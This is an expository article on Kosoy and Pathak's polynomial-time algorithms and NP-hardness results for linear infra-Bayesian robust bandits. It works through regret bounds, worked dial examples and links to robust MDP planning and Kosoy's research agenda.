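Kosoy's 2024 thesis on robust bandits did not address computation. In a later comment on *linear infra bayesian bandits*, a post about the thesis, Kosoy wrote that an efficient algorithm was still missing, probably "just because nobody got around to solving it". In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak published an efficient algorithm for a special case, which confirmed the guess there. They also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so the guess is probably wrong for some of those.

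### Round sets and linear laws

In each round the learner picks an arm x from a ball and then sees an outcome y, which is a point in a second ball. A ball here can have any number of dimensions, so an interval and a disc both count. The arms have d_X dimensions and the outcomes have d_D. The reward is linear, r(x, y) = a·x + b·y, and the learner knows a and b. As in the thesis, a law is a list of linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy:

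Cy + Bx + d = 0.

The learner is given the number of equations and the number of rounds, but not the matrices B and C or the vector d.

For example, suppose the arm is a dial with settings from −1 to 1. The outcome is a point (u, v) in a disc of radius 1, and the reward is u + v. The true law is that u averages 0.6x, and Murphy controls v. Murphy's worst choice at setting x is the lowest point of the disc on the vertical line u = 0.6x, so the guarantee is

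0.6x − √(1 − 0.36x²).

This is −0.2 at x = 1, −1 at x = 0 and −1.4 at x = −1. The best setting is therefore x = 1, which gives V\* = −0.2. The learner doesn't know the number 0.6, or even that the equation involves u rather than v.

The law must also satisfy the thesis's condition on angles. For any arm and any point p that satisfies the equations but lies outside the outcome ball, the distance from p to the ball must be at least S times the distance from p to the nearest outcome the law allows. Here S is a fixed cutoff between 0 and 1. This condition keeps the line or plane of solutions from being too close to tangent to the ball.

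The law u = x violates the condition because at x = 1 the line u = 1 touches the disc only at (1, 0). The true guarantee at x = 1 is therefore 1, but a learner that misjudged u by 0.005 would think Murphy could choose the point (0.995, −0.1), where the reward is only 0.895. Under the law u = 0.6x, the same error lowers the apparent guarantee at x = 1 from −0.2 to about −0.209, a change one twelfth as large. This law satisfies the condition for any S up to 0.8.

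The regret bound grows with 1/S, so Kosoy and Pathak count 1/S itself, rather than its number of digits, towards the length of the problem's description. A learner that is efficient in their sense may therefore take a million times as long, or longer, when S is one millionth as when S is 1.

### An ellipsoid that grows

The learner in the thesis has to search a complicated set of hypotheses, whereas the new learners keep only a summary of the outcomes they have seen.

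Each arm x and outcome y together form one vector, w = (1, x, y). The law's equations are then linear in w with no constant term, so the vectors that satisfy them form a linear subspace L. This lets the learner apply what it learns at one arm to others. In the dial example, if the average outcome is (0.6, −0.8) at setting 1 and (−0.6, −0.8) at setting −1, then (0, −0.8) must be a possible average at setting 0, because its vector lies halfway between the other two.

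Without noise, the learner could record the subspace spanned by its observations. It might never find all of L, but it doesn't need the directions that Murphy never uses. With noise, no observation lies exactly in L, so the learner keeps an ellipsoid that is long in the directions it has seen and thin in the others. A matrix V defines the ellipsoid. The quantity

p(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w

measures how unfamiliar an outcome is, and the ellipsoid consists of the vectors for which it is at most 1.

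The first of the two learners plays in blocks of n rounds and keeps the same arm throughout each block:

1. For each arm, it treats an outcome y as possible only if (1, x, y) lies in the ellipsoid.
2. If some arm has no possible outcome, it plays that arm. Otherwise it plays the arm whose worst possible outcome has the highest reward.
3. At the end of the block it averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it adds w̄w̄ᵀ to V, where w̄ is the vector for the arm and the average. This stretches the ellipsoid to include w̄.

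This is a form of optimism. The learner leaves out outcomes that Murphy could produce but hasn't yet, so it may overestimate an arm's value but rarely underestimates it by much.

In the dial example, the learner divides a million rounds into blocks of 10,000. The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius 0.01, which contains no vector whose first entry is 1, so the learner may begin with any setting. The table shows one possible run, ignoring noise.

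| Block | Setting | Average outcome | Reward per round | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −1 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 onwards | 1 | (0.6, −0.8) or better | −0.2 or more | 0 or less |

After the first block, setting −1 still has no possible outcome, so the learner tries it. Murphy is generous there, and the learner concludes that −1 guarantees about 0.2. In the third block Murphy stops being generous, and the learner loses 12,000 compared with V\*. The average now falls outside the ellipsoid. After enlarging the ellipsoid, the learner sees how bad setting −1 is and goes back to setting 1. Its total regret is about 8,000, or 0.008 per round.

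### Why the first learner's regret is of order T^(2/3)

The noise in an average of n outcomes is of order 1/√n. With high probability, every point of the ellipsoid is therefore within about 1/√n of L, up to factors for the dimensions and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak then show that an outcome close to satisfying the law can't pay much less than the arm's true guarantee v(x). After rescaling both balls to radius 1, they obtain

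r(x, y) ≥ v(x) − G × (distance from w to L), with G = √3 × (1 + 1/S) × ‖b‖,

where ‖b‖ is the length of the vector b. The factor 1 + 1/S comes from the tangency condition, which limits how far a point near the plane of solutions can be from an outcome that the law allows.

If a block's average lies inside the ellipsoid, the learner had already counted that average as possible, so it earned at least the worst case it had calculated for the arm. It chose the arm because this worst case was the highest available. For the truly best arm, the calculated worst case was at least V\* minus a term of order 1/√n. The learner therefore loses at most about 1/√n per round, or √n over the whole block.

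A block whose average lies outside the ellipsoid can cost an amount of order n, as the third block did in the example. But there can't be many of these. Each enlargement more than doubles the determinant of V, which is proportional to the square of the ellipsoid's volume. The vectors w have length at most √3, which limits how large the ellipsoid can become. With q = 1 + d_X + d_D entries in w, the number of enlargements is at most

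q × (4 + 2 log₂ n).

There are about T/n blocks. Ordinary blocks add at most about T/√n to the regret in total, and blocks that lead to an enlargement add about n log n. Longer blocks reduce the first amount and increase the second, and setting n = T^(2/3) makes both of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

### Ending a block as soon as it goes wrong

In the third block of the example, the first learner could have detected the change long before round 10,000. Shortening all the blocks would make every average noisier, so the second learner varies their length according to the outcomes, which reduces the regret to order √T.

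An AI model found this improvement, according to a disclosure at the end of the paper. Kosoy and Pathak say that they brainstormed many times with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and later GPT 6 over a few months. They proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly by themselves, with some help from GPT in finding relevant literature. They then gave their notes to GPT 6 Astra, which improved the bound to √T. AI models also drafted the appendix proofs from the notes and detailed writing guidelines, and the two researchers revised the drafts over several rounds. They describe the main text as largely human-written.

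The second learner replaces the sharp boundary of the ellipsoid with a price. It gives each arm the score

U(x) = min over all y in the outcome ball of [r(x, y) + λ p(x, y)],

and plays the arm with the highest score. Murphy may now choose any outcome, but has to pay λ times its unfamiliarity. V starts as the identity matrix.

To see how the score controls regret, start with the earlier inequality in terms of unfamiliarity. With high probability, v(x) ≤ r(x, y) + c√p(x, y) for every arm and outcome, where c is G times a factor that depends on the dimensions and on logarithms of T. For any p ≥ 0,

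c√p ≤ λp + c²/(4λ),

because the difference between the two sides is a square. Every arm's score is therefore at least its true guarantee minus c²/(4λ), and the highest score is at least V\* − c²/(4λ). But the score of the arm played is a minimum over outcomes, so it is at most r(x, y) + λp(x, y) for any particular y. Together these give

V\* − r(x, y) ≤ λ p(x, y) + c²/(4λ).

Now let ȳ be the average of the first n outcomes in a block. Since the reward is linear, the regret in the block so far is n times V\* − r(x, ȳ), and so it is at most

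λ × n p(x, ȳ) + n c²/(4λ).

The learner can calculate n p(x, ȳ) after every round. It ends the block the first time this number reaches 1, and then adds n w̄w̄ᵀ to V. The squared noise in an average of n outcomes is of order 1/n, so the weight n keeps a long block from adding more noise to V than a short one.

A single outcome can't raise n p(x, ȳ) above 4, so each block adds at most 4λ to the regret, plus c²/(4λ) per round. Each completed block at least doubles the determinant of V, so there are at most about q log₂(1 + 3T/q) completed blocks. The total regret is therefore of order λ log T + T/λ, ignoring further logarithms and factors that depend on the dimensions and S. Setting λ to √T makes both terms of order √T, up to logarithms.

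In the dial example without noise, if the learner keeps playing setting 1 and the outcomes keep averaging (0.6, −0.8), the blocks last 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, so twenty blocks cover a million rounds. Now suppose a block at setting −1 has lasted 10,000 rounds, with outcomes averaging (−0.6, 0.8), when Murphy switches to (−0.6, −0.8). If the learner has seen nothing like this before, it ends the block in fewer than 80 more rounds and loses less than 100 after the switch, compared with 12,000 in the third block of the earlier run.

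No learner can improve on √T regret by more than logarithmic factors. Suppose the outcome is a single number equal to the reward, and the law fixes its mean at θ·x for an unknown θ. Murphy can then imitate any ordinary linear bandit by always choosing that bandit's reward distribution. Varsha Dani, Thomas Hayes and Sham Kakade proved in 2008 that worst-case regret in ordinary linear bandits is at least of order √T, so the same lower bound holds here.

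### Choosing the arm by a single maximisation

Updating V and checking the stopping rule take only matrix arithmetic. Choosing the arm is the hard step, because the learner must find the arm x with the highest score, and each score is a minimum over outcomes. Computing that minimum for one arm is an easy convex problem, but there are infinitely many arms.

Kosoy and Pathak turn the inner minimum into a maximum. The unfamiliarity penalty is quadratic in w, and a convex quadratic is the upper edge of the straight lines or flat planes below it. In one dimension,

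λw² = max over z of [zw − z²/(4λ)].

For instance, with λ = 1 and w = 3, the best z is 6, which gives 18 − 9 = 9. The same identity holds for vectors, with zᵀVz in place of z². After this step the score is a minimum over y of a maximum over z. The expression is linear in y and concave in z, so a theorem of Maurice Sion allows the two operations to change places. The minimum over y then has an explicit solution, because the smallest value of k·y over a ball of radius 1 is −‖k‖. This leaves

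U(x) = a·x + max over z of [z₀ + z_X·x − ‖b + z_D‖ − zᵀVz/(4λ)],

where z₀, z_X and z_D are the parts of z that correspond to the 1, the arm and the outcome in w. The learner can restrict z to a ball of radius 4λ.

The learner now maximises over x and z together. A new variable s replaces the norm ‖b + z_D‖, subject to s ≥ 0 and ‖b + z_D‖² ≤ s². The result is a quadratic program, meaning that its objective and constraints are all polynomials of degree at most two. The product z_X·x makes it non-concave, so a local search method could stop at an arm that is only locally best.

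Such problems are very hard in general. *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry* (2014) explains that even deciding whether a system of quadratic equations has a real solution is NP-hard, but that polynomial-time algorithms exist if the number of equations is fixed. The learner's program has only six constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have, because a ball needs only one quadratic inequality in any dimension. A cube in a hundred dimensions would need two hundred linear inequalities. *Complexity, Exactness, and Rationality in Polynomial Optimization* (2020) points out that the known analyses do not cover systems with arbitrarily many linear inequalities, even if only two of the inequalities are quadratic.

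The solver comes from *A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem* (Bienstock, 2014), an optimisation theory paper on quadratic programs with a fixed number of quadratic constraints, at least one of which confines the variables to an ellipsoid. The solver either proves that no solution exists or finds a point that violates each constraint by at most ε and comes within ε of the best value. It runs in time polynomial in the length of the input and in log(1/ε).

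To test whether the objective can reach a given value, Bienstock adds variables that turn the inequalities into quadratic equations on a sphere. A subroutine then decides whether the equations have an approximate solution. The theorem assumes that a suitable subroutine exists, and Bienstock notes that earlier methods by Barvinok and by Grigoriev and Pasechnik can serve as one. A binary search that repeats this test finds the best value, and further searches fix the variables one at a time to produce a point.

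An approximate answer from the solver is good enough for the learner. Kosoy and Pathak shift the solver's output slightly so that it satisfies all the constraints exactly, and show that the resulting arm's score is within 1/T of the best. Over T rounds, this adds at most 1 to the regret.

The first learner can also run in polynomial time, but less simply. It solves one program to check whether some arm has no possible outcome, and often a second to choose the best arm. Each program has nine constraints. The second program may have no maximum when the ellipsoid only just touches the set of outcomes, so the learner doubles the ellipsoid's size before calculating the scores. This doubles one term of the regret bound but leaves the rate at T^(2/3).

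### How regret depends on the dimensions and on S

The full bound for the second learner, ignoring logarithms and a negligible term of order 1/T, is

[q + (1 + 1/S)² × ‖b‖² × q × d_D] × √T,

where q = 1 + d_X + d_D and ‖b‖ is again the length of b after rescaling. The number of equations in the law doesn't appear.

If the arms and the outcomes each have 10 dimensions, q × d_D is 210. With 100 dimensions each, it is 20,100, about 96 times as much. The bound on average regret falls only as 1/√T, so the learner would need roughly 9,000 times as many rounds to get the same bound. The factor (1 + 1/S)² can also be large. It is 4 when S = 1, 9 when S = 1/2 and 121 when S = 1/10.

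For an ordinary d-dimensional linear bandit, S is 1 and the outcome is one number, so the bound is of order d√T, which matches the classical rate.

It is unclear whether the learner could depend less on S. Kosoy proved that bounds of this general kind must depend on S, but that proof used outcomes from a cone instead of a ball. Kosoy and Pathak proved a matching lower bound only for the growth with T.

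Part of the dependence on S comes from the choice of λ. The more detailed version of the bound is

4λ(J + 1) + c²T/(4λ),

where J is the limit on the number of completed blocks. Setting λ = √T has the advantage that the learner doesn't need to know S. But c contains the factor 1 + 1/S, so the second term is usually much larger than the first. A larger λ that balanced the terms would make the bound proportional to 1 + 1/S instead of its square. It would also replace q × d_D with q × √d_D. The learner could choose such a λ, since the problem's description includes S.

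### What polynomial time would mean in practice

The learner calls the solver, which is the slow step, only once per block. In the dial example q is 4, so a million rounds contain at most 80 blocks. In the remaining rounds the learner only updates an average and multiplies it by a four-by-four matrix.

A single call could still take a very long time. For the dial example, the quadratic program has six variables and six constraints. In Bienstock's construction, each test of a possible value becomes a system of 14 quadratic equations in 20 unknowns, and finding the arm may take hundreds of binary searches, each with many such tests. The theorem provides a separate polynomial for each number of constraints, but its degree is not given. If the degree were as high as the number of equations, one test would take about 20¹⁴ steps, or more than fifty years at a billion steps per second.

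This method isn't needed for one dial, because the score of any single arm is easy to compute and a programmer could calculate it at a thousand settings and pick the best. That becomes impractical with many dials, since 20 dials with 100 settings each have 10⁴⁰ combinations. A practical learner would then probably use a general-purpose optimiser and accept some risk of missing the best arm, in which case the theorem's regret bound would no longer apply. Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments, so it isn't known how well this would work.

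The regret bound also becomes useful only when T is very large. In the dial example with a cutoff of S = 1/2, the detailed bound is worse than the trivial bound, T times the full range of the reward, until T reaches about two trillion. Choosing λ to balance the two terms would lower this to about half a billion. These figures come from worst-case constants in the proof, but in the noiseless run above, even the slower first learner found the right setting after three blocks.

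## Proofs of hardness and the proposed ways around them

The polynomial-time learner for robust bandits works only when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and the arm appears in the law's equations only as an added term. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that three small relaxations of these conditions make the problem NP-hard, which puts their special case "at the boundary of what is tractable". A fourth proof shows that learning can be intractable even when planning is easy.

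### Using a learner to plan

The proofs for the three relaxations concern planning, where the agent already knows the law and only has to find the best arm. If planning is intractable, learning is too, because anyone with an efficient learner could use it to plan. They would run the learner on a simulated bandit and play Murphy's part, answering each arm with an outcome whose reward is close to the lowest the known law allows. A learner with low regret chooses good arms in most rounds, so an arm from a randomly chosen round is probably close to the best. For example, if the learner's regret is at most 10√T, a simulation of 360,000 rounds yields an arm within 0.1 of the best with probability at least 2/3.

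### Outcomes and arms with corners

The first relaxation replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. The proof encodes MAX-CUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. A graph with 60 points can be divided in almost 600 quadrillion ways.

In the encoding, an arm assigns a flow to each line of the graph, and the squares of the flows add up to at most 1. Each point has a net flow in or out. The outcome has two coordinates for each point, plus a spare one. The law fixes the expected difference between a point's two coordinates at γ times the point's net flow, where γ is a small constant. The reward is the sum of the coordinates except the spare one. Murphy minimizes the expected reward by setting one coordinate of each pair to zero, so the guaranteed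 expected reward is γ times the sum of the absolute values of the net flows.

To make that sum large, the agent should divide the points into sources and sinks and send equal flows along the lines from sources to sinks. If k lines run between the two groups, the guarantee is 2γ√k. In a square with four points and four lines, grouping opposite corners together cuts all four lines and guarantees 4γ, while grouping neighbours together cuts two lines and guarantees about 2.8γ. Because the guarantee grows with k, the size of the largest cut can be calculated from the value of the best arm.

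The second relaxation keeps the ball of outcomes but lets the arms form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Here an arm assigns each point of the graph a number between −1 and 1, so the arms form a cube. The outcome has one coordinate for each line, plus a coordinate s for the reward. The law sets each line's coordinate to a small multiple of the difference between the numbers at its ends. The squares of all the coordinates add up to at most 1, so large differences leave Murphy less room to make s negative. The agent's best arm therefore assigns every point −1 or 1 so that as many lines as possible join a −1 to a 1, which is again MAX-CUT.

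When the arms form a polytope and the law consists of linear equations of the original kind, some corner is a best arm. This is because Murphy can answer a mixture of two arms with the same mixture of the worst outcomes for each, so mixing never raises the guarantee above the average of the two arms' guarantees. But a polytope can have a huge number of corners, even when it has few faces. A 20-dimensional cube has 40 faces and more than a million corners.

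A simplex is a tractable exception because it has few corners (21 in 20 dimensions). The learner can treat each corner as an arm and run Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. Exp3 runs in polynomial time, and its regret over T rounds on a d-dimensional simplex is of order √(dT), ignoring logarithms. The same method works for any robust bandit with few enough arms to list, because Exp3 makes no assumptions about how the rewards arise.

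### One more factor in the equations

The third relaxation keeps both balls but lets the coordinates of the arm multiply those of the outcome. The equations are then linear in the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis separately, a form Kosoy's thesis already allowed. With the extra factor, the equations can force some coordinates of the outcome to equal products of three coordinates of the arm. A reward that is linear in the outcome can then be a cubic polynomial in the arm, and maximizing a cubic over a ball is NP-hard.

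The proof encodes CLIQUE, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k points that all have lines to one another. It uses a theorem that Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus published in 1965. Each point of a graph gets a weight, the weights total 1, and the products of the weights at the two ends of every line are added up. The theorem says that this sum reaches its maximum when the weight is spread evenly over the largest clique. For a largest clique of size ω, the maximum is ½(1 − 1/ω), which is 1/4 for two joined points, 1/3 for a triangle and 3/8 for a clique of four. The maximum of Kosoy and Pathak's cubic depends on the same quantity, so the size of the largest clique can be calculated from the value of the best arm.

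In this construction, the law allows only one expected outcome for each arm, so Murphy cannot affect the expected reward. All the hypotheses in the class also make the same predictions, so the learner has nothing to learn from data. The only difficulty is computing the best arm.

### Easy planning and hard learning

The fourth proof addresses whether learning would be easy if the learner could call on a fast planner for any law. Each law corresponds to a hidden group U of k points out of n, and each arm to a guess A of the same size. The learner sees a graph on the n points in every round. The law requires a line between every pair of points in U, and Murphy decides which other pairs have lines. The reward is the share of pairs in A that have a line. Anyone who knows U can guarantee a reward of 1 by playing A = U, so planning takes only about n² steps.

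Suppose that Murphy shows the same graph in every round and that this graph contains a clique of size k. The law for that clique allows this and guarantees a value of 1. To keep its regret low, the learner must soon find a clique by naming k points that all have lines to one another. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion possible groups of points. A guess with one line missing earns 44/45, so it adds 1/45 to the regret each time. More data would not help, since the learner sees the whole graph in the first round.

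This proof requires that Murphy, the adversary, be able to show the learner any graph. If each law also specified how the remaining lines arise, for example by coin flips, the learner would mostly face typical graphs, and the proof would not apply.

These results all depend on standard assumptions in complexity theory. If an efficient deterministic learner existed, P would equal NP. For randomised learners, the conclusions involve the classes BPP and RP. BPP contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can answer correctly with probability at least two thirds on every input. For problems in RP, the algorithm must also never answer "yes" wrongly.

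| Change to the tractable case | Problem encoded | A randomised learner would imply | A deterministic learner would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes form a simplex | MAX-CUT | NP ⊆ BPP | P = NP |
| Arms form a polytope | MAX-CUT | NP ⊆ BPP | P = NP |
| Arm multiplies outcome | CLIQUE | NP ⊆ BPP | P = NP |
| Planning is easy, but the law is unknown | CLIQUE | NP = RP | P = NP |

The last row's entry differs because the learner's guesses are easy to check, which makes a false "yes" impossible. Few researchers expect either conclusion to be true.

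The theorems apply to learners whose average regret shrinks towards zero at a polynomial rate on every problem of the given kind. They don't rule out a learner that accepts a small fixed loss. In the cube construction with 100 lines, rewards run from −1 to 1, but the guarantees of the best and worst arms differ by only about 0.00125, so a learner that tolerates a loss of 0.002 per round could play any arm. The proofs leave open whether learning to within a fixed loss is tractable in general.

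### Planning when the world has states

Operations researchers have long studied a similar problem of planning a sequence of decisions. A Markov decision process (MDP) is like a POMDP except that the agent can see the state. In a robust MDP, the planner knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the model to two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

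Planning is tractable if the uncertainty is rectangular, meaning that Murphy chooses the probabilities for each state independently of the others. The planner can then work backwards, as in the example of the tigers, and solve one small worst-case problem for each state. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), this gives a policy within ε of the best in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the length of the uncertainty set's description, 1/(1 − γ) and log(1/ε), where γ is the discount factor. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves that, if the set for each state and action is a polytope, checking exactly whether a given policy guarantees a given value also takes polynomial time, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same state.

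Even in the rectangular case, how hard the problem is depends on the shape of the sets. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, studied sets that contain all distributions within some distance of an estimate. When the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, or the largest of them, a standard algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the inputs have. For distances in between, such as the Euclidean one, Asadi found hardness results.

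Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that planning without rectangularity is NP-hard even for convex sets. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) presents a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, in which the agent has no decisions to make. A walker moves between the points of a graph along one-way lines and earns 1 on every visit to the starting point. Murphy sets the probabilities of the moves and tries to keep the walker away from the start. The probabilities of the moves into each point must add up to 1, just as those of the moves out of it do, and this condition links Murphy's choices across all the points.

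Under this condition, the walker's average time to return to the start can't exceed the number of points, n, so the discounted total reward is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). Murphy can reach this bound only if the walker always returns after exactly n steps, which requires the graph to have a Hamiltonian cycle, a tour that visits every point once and ends where it began. With five points and γ = 0.9, such a tour gives a total of about 2.44, while a loop through only four points gives about 2.91. Deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle is NP-hard, so computing the worst case for this single policy is also NP-hard.

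Researchers have looked for weaker kinds of independence that would keep planning easy. One candidate is r-rectangularity, in which every transition distribution is built from the same r factors and Murphy chooses each factor separately. The shared factors link Murphy's choices in different states, but dynamic programming can still compute a policy's worst case efficiently, according to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*.

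In the infra-MDPs described earlier, Murphy picks from a separate credal set for each state and action at every step, so the uncertainty is rectangular. This makes planning easier but can weaken the guarantee. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't initially know which is which. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always picks at random gets a total of about 2.37, while one that remembers the result of its first choice and acts on it gets about 4.29. If Murphy could switch the two actions before every choice, remembering would be useless and no policy could guarantee more than 2.37.

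Infra-Bayesianism can avoid this loss by treating the two possibilities as separate laws, so that the agent learns which one is true. A designer who wants tractable planning should therefore represent the possible values of a fixed unknown fact as separate laws, and let Murphy choose only what may change from step to step. But this moves some of the difficulty from planning to learning, and the clique example shows that learning can be harder than planning.

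The choice of benchmark affects how much computation an agent needs, as well as how much data. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers a planner that tries to minimise its worst-case regret instead of maximising its worst-case reward. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for the actual transition probabilities. This problem is NP-hard even when the uncertainty is rectangular. So the infra-Bayesian benchmark, which compares the agent only with what the law guarantees, is also easier to plan for in this setting.

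### Costs that every Bayesian agent bears

A designer might want the agent to consider every short program that runs within a fixed time limit, since this class would contain most models that scientists could write down. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that restricting the programs in the Solomonoff prior in this way typically makes the agent computable but still intractable.

Encryption shows why a class of short, fast programs can be hard to learn. A stream cipher turns a short secret key into a long sequence of bits. If the cipher is secure, no feasible program can tell this sequence from coin flips without the key. A short, fast program with the key built in can produce the whole sequence, so the designer's class contains one such program for every key. With a 100-bit key, a few hundred bits of data are usually enough in principle to identify the right key. A Bayesian learner would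 still have to find it among about 10³⁰ possibilities, and any efficient learner that predicted the next bit much better than chance would have broken the cipher. The argument assumes that secure ciphers exist, which is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP.

An infra-Bayesian agent has the same problem if its class includes these programs, because an ordinary environment is a special case of a law. Traps, which are actions with irreversible effects, also make planning hard for both kinds of agent. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, when traps are possible, even approximating the best policy for a Bayesian prior is NP-hard, including when there are only a few hypotheses and each is a deterministic MDP with few states.

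Even polynomial-time planning can be infeasible, because the polynomial is usually in the number of states, and a world of 20 objects that can each be in ten conditions has 10²⁰ states. A short description of the environment doesn't guarantee fast learning either. Suppose a terminal gives a reward only when the agent types the right 30-bit password, and otherwise makes the agent start again. This environment is simple to describe and has no traps, but any learner needs on the order of a billion attempts.

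Murphy's choices make some problems computationally harder. In the simplex and cube constructions, if the law fixed the expected outcome completely, the expected reward would be a linear function of the arm, and the best arm would be easy to find. Similarly, evaluating a policy in an ordinary MDP only requires solving a system of linear equations, but in a robust MDP it can be NP-hard. The cubic example, however, would be just as hard for an ordinary Bayesian.

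Partial laws can also save computation, because an agent can leave out whatever is too computationally demanding to model. It could drop the cipher programs from its class and accept what it can guarantee without predicting those bits. The two-state model of the tigers saved work in the same way. Whether infra-Bayesianism raises or lowers the total computation therefore depends on the laws the designer chooses.

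### Restricted structure and oracles

The most direct response to the hardness results is to look for other classes of laws that avoid them. The proven cases so far include linear laws on balls and problems with few arms, while rectangular uncertainty makes planning tractable when there are few states. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes what Kosoy would like instead, a "frugal universal prior" that favours simple hypotheses and is rich enough for sophisticated models of the real world. Finding the best policy for each hypothesis would be feasible, and if there were no traps, a feasible algorithm would learn the class with a good regret bound. Kosoy suspected in 2023 that this learning requirement was strictly stronger than the planning requirement, and the clique construction confirms this for robust bandits.

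Nobody has found such a prior. The known classes with efficient algorithms, such as communicating MDPs with few states, are too limited to describe the real world and usually don't favour simpler hypotheses. Kosoy also suggests looking for approximation algorithms for Bayesian planning with traps. The hardness result doesn't rule them out, but Kosoy thinks good approximations would be much less likely if the problem turned out to be harder than everything in NP.

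Theorists often separate the difficulties of a problem by assuming an oracle, a black box that solves one part of it instantly. Kosoy and Pathak's fourth theorem shows that a planning oracle is not enough, and they ask whether some natural set of oracles would be enough. An oracle that took all the observations and returned the most promising law compatible with them would solve the clique example. But a program that replaced the oracle in that example would have to find cliques itself, so the result would be useful only where practical solvers work well.

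An encouraging precedent comes from online learning, where Nika Haghtalab and colleagues showed in 2022 that learning can be efficient with an optimisation oracle if the adversary must choose smooth distributions, which can't concentrate too much probability in any small region. These distributions form a credal set, so this adversary is a special case of Murphy. But their learner knows the credal set in advance, while a robust bandit learner has to discover it.

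### Building hypotheses from parts

If the 20 objects in the earlier example don't affect one another, the agent can store 20 tables with ten entries each instead of one table with 10²⁰. Kosoy hopes that a language for combining small models into large ones would let an agent exploit such structure. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* names several candidates besides infra-Bayesian logic. One of them, compositional polytope-MDPs, combines models either by joining parts that don't interact or by stacking processes that run on different timescales. Kosoy reports that the best policy can be computed in time polynomial in the length of the model's description, which could be far shorter than a list of all the states.

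That result concerns planning with complete hypotheses. The agenda lists regret bounds, efficient learners and an infra-Bayesian version as future work. Another candidate, string machines, builds automata from diagrams borrowed from category theory. The full language can express any computation, so it has to be restricted. Kosoy lists as a research problem how much the restricted versions can express.

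In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for the research group CORAL, Kosoy hoped that a theory of compositional learning would exponentially reduce the need for data and computation. The theory might also explain why deep learning generalises so well, or lead to competing algorithms with strong guarantees. The proposal gives no theorem showing this.

The hardness results suggest that how the parts interact will be crucial. In the cubic example, each equation is simple and involves only a few coordinates, but chaining them together is enough to encode CLIQUE. A compositional language would have to rule out such chains, or at least limit their length, without excluding the models people care about.

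### Agents that learn about computations

Kosoy proposes dealing with traps by using a metacognitive agent, an approach originally called Turing reinforcement learning. This agent acts on the world and can also run programs of its choice and observe their outputs. It forms beliefs about what programs will output and connects these to its beliefs about the world. No agent can compute every program's output, so its beliefs about outputs must be incomplete, and sets of probabilities are a natural way to represent incomplete beliefs.

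Running a program is usually harmless, even when acting in the world is dangerous. If the agent survives long enough, it could therefore learn most of the facts about computations that it needs and use them to approximate the best Bayesian policy without falling into traps. It might also learn to improve its own learning algorithm.

Theorists have proved results for a much simpler task, learning an unknown finite automaton. The learner may run the automaton on any input, and it may propose a complete description and receive a counterexample if the description is wrong. Known algorithms succeed after a number of these queries that is polynomial in the size of the smallest correct automaton. An agent can't ask the world for counterexamples directly, but if it has to keep predicting outputs, each wrong prediction serves as one. Extending this to the richer string machines, and then to agents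 that also act, is planned but not yet done.

The hardness theorems still apply to a metacognitive agent that runs in polynomial time, because the agent and all the programs it calls together form a polynomial-time system. The realistic hope is that many real-world problems, unlike the worst cases, have shortcuts that such an agent could discover.

### From robust bandits to reinforcement learning

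Kosoy and Pathak would also like to use their technique for tabular reinforcement learning, where the agent keeps a separate entry for each state and action. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 regret bound shows that a moderate amount of data is enough when Murphy chooses the transitions, but their learner is not computationally efficient.

In tabular reinforcement learning, Murphy chooses separately for each state, action and step, so the agent can plan for a known law by working backwards, as long as each credal set has a convenient description. Whether the agent can learn the law efficiently is an open question. The bandit learner's solver needs only six constraints because the arms and outcomes form balls. In tabular reinforcement learning, the arms are whole policies, the outcomes are sequences of states, and the probabilities form simplices. These have many flat faces, so they would require more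 constraints than the solver's fixed limit allows. A successful learner would probably need to replace that solver with something closer to backward planning.

### A design to run or an ideal for analysis

How much computational hardness matters depends on what infra-Bayesianism is for. Steven Byrnes, who approaches AI safety by studying the algorithms of the human brain, wrote in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021) that infra-Bayesianism "might turn out to be computationally intractable in practice". Byrnes preferred prediction markets as a model for combining partial hypotheses because they seemed closer to how the brain works. But he added that infra-Bayesianism could still be useful for clarifying concepts and proving theorems, and wondered whether that might be its purpose.

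Kosoy saw no reason to think infra-Bayesianism less tractable than the prediction-market approach, and replied that "it has tractable algorithms in some simple special cases". Kosoy and Pathak's learner is a substantial later example of such an algorithm. The two approaches now overlap, because Appel and Kosoy's 2025 method uses a prediction market to estimate the true law, although the market needs far too many bettors.

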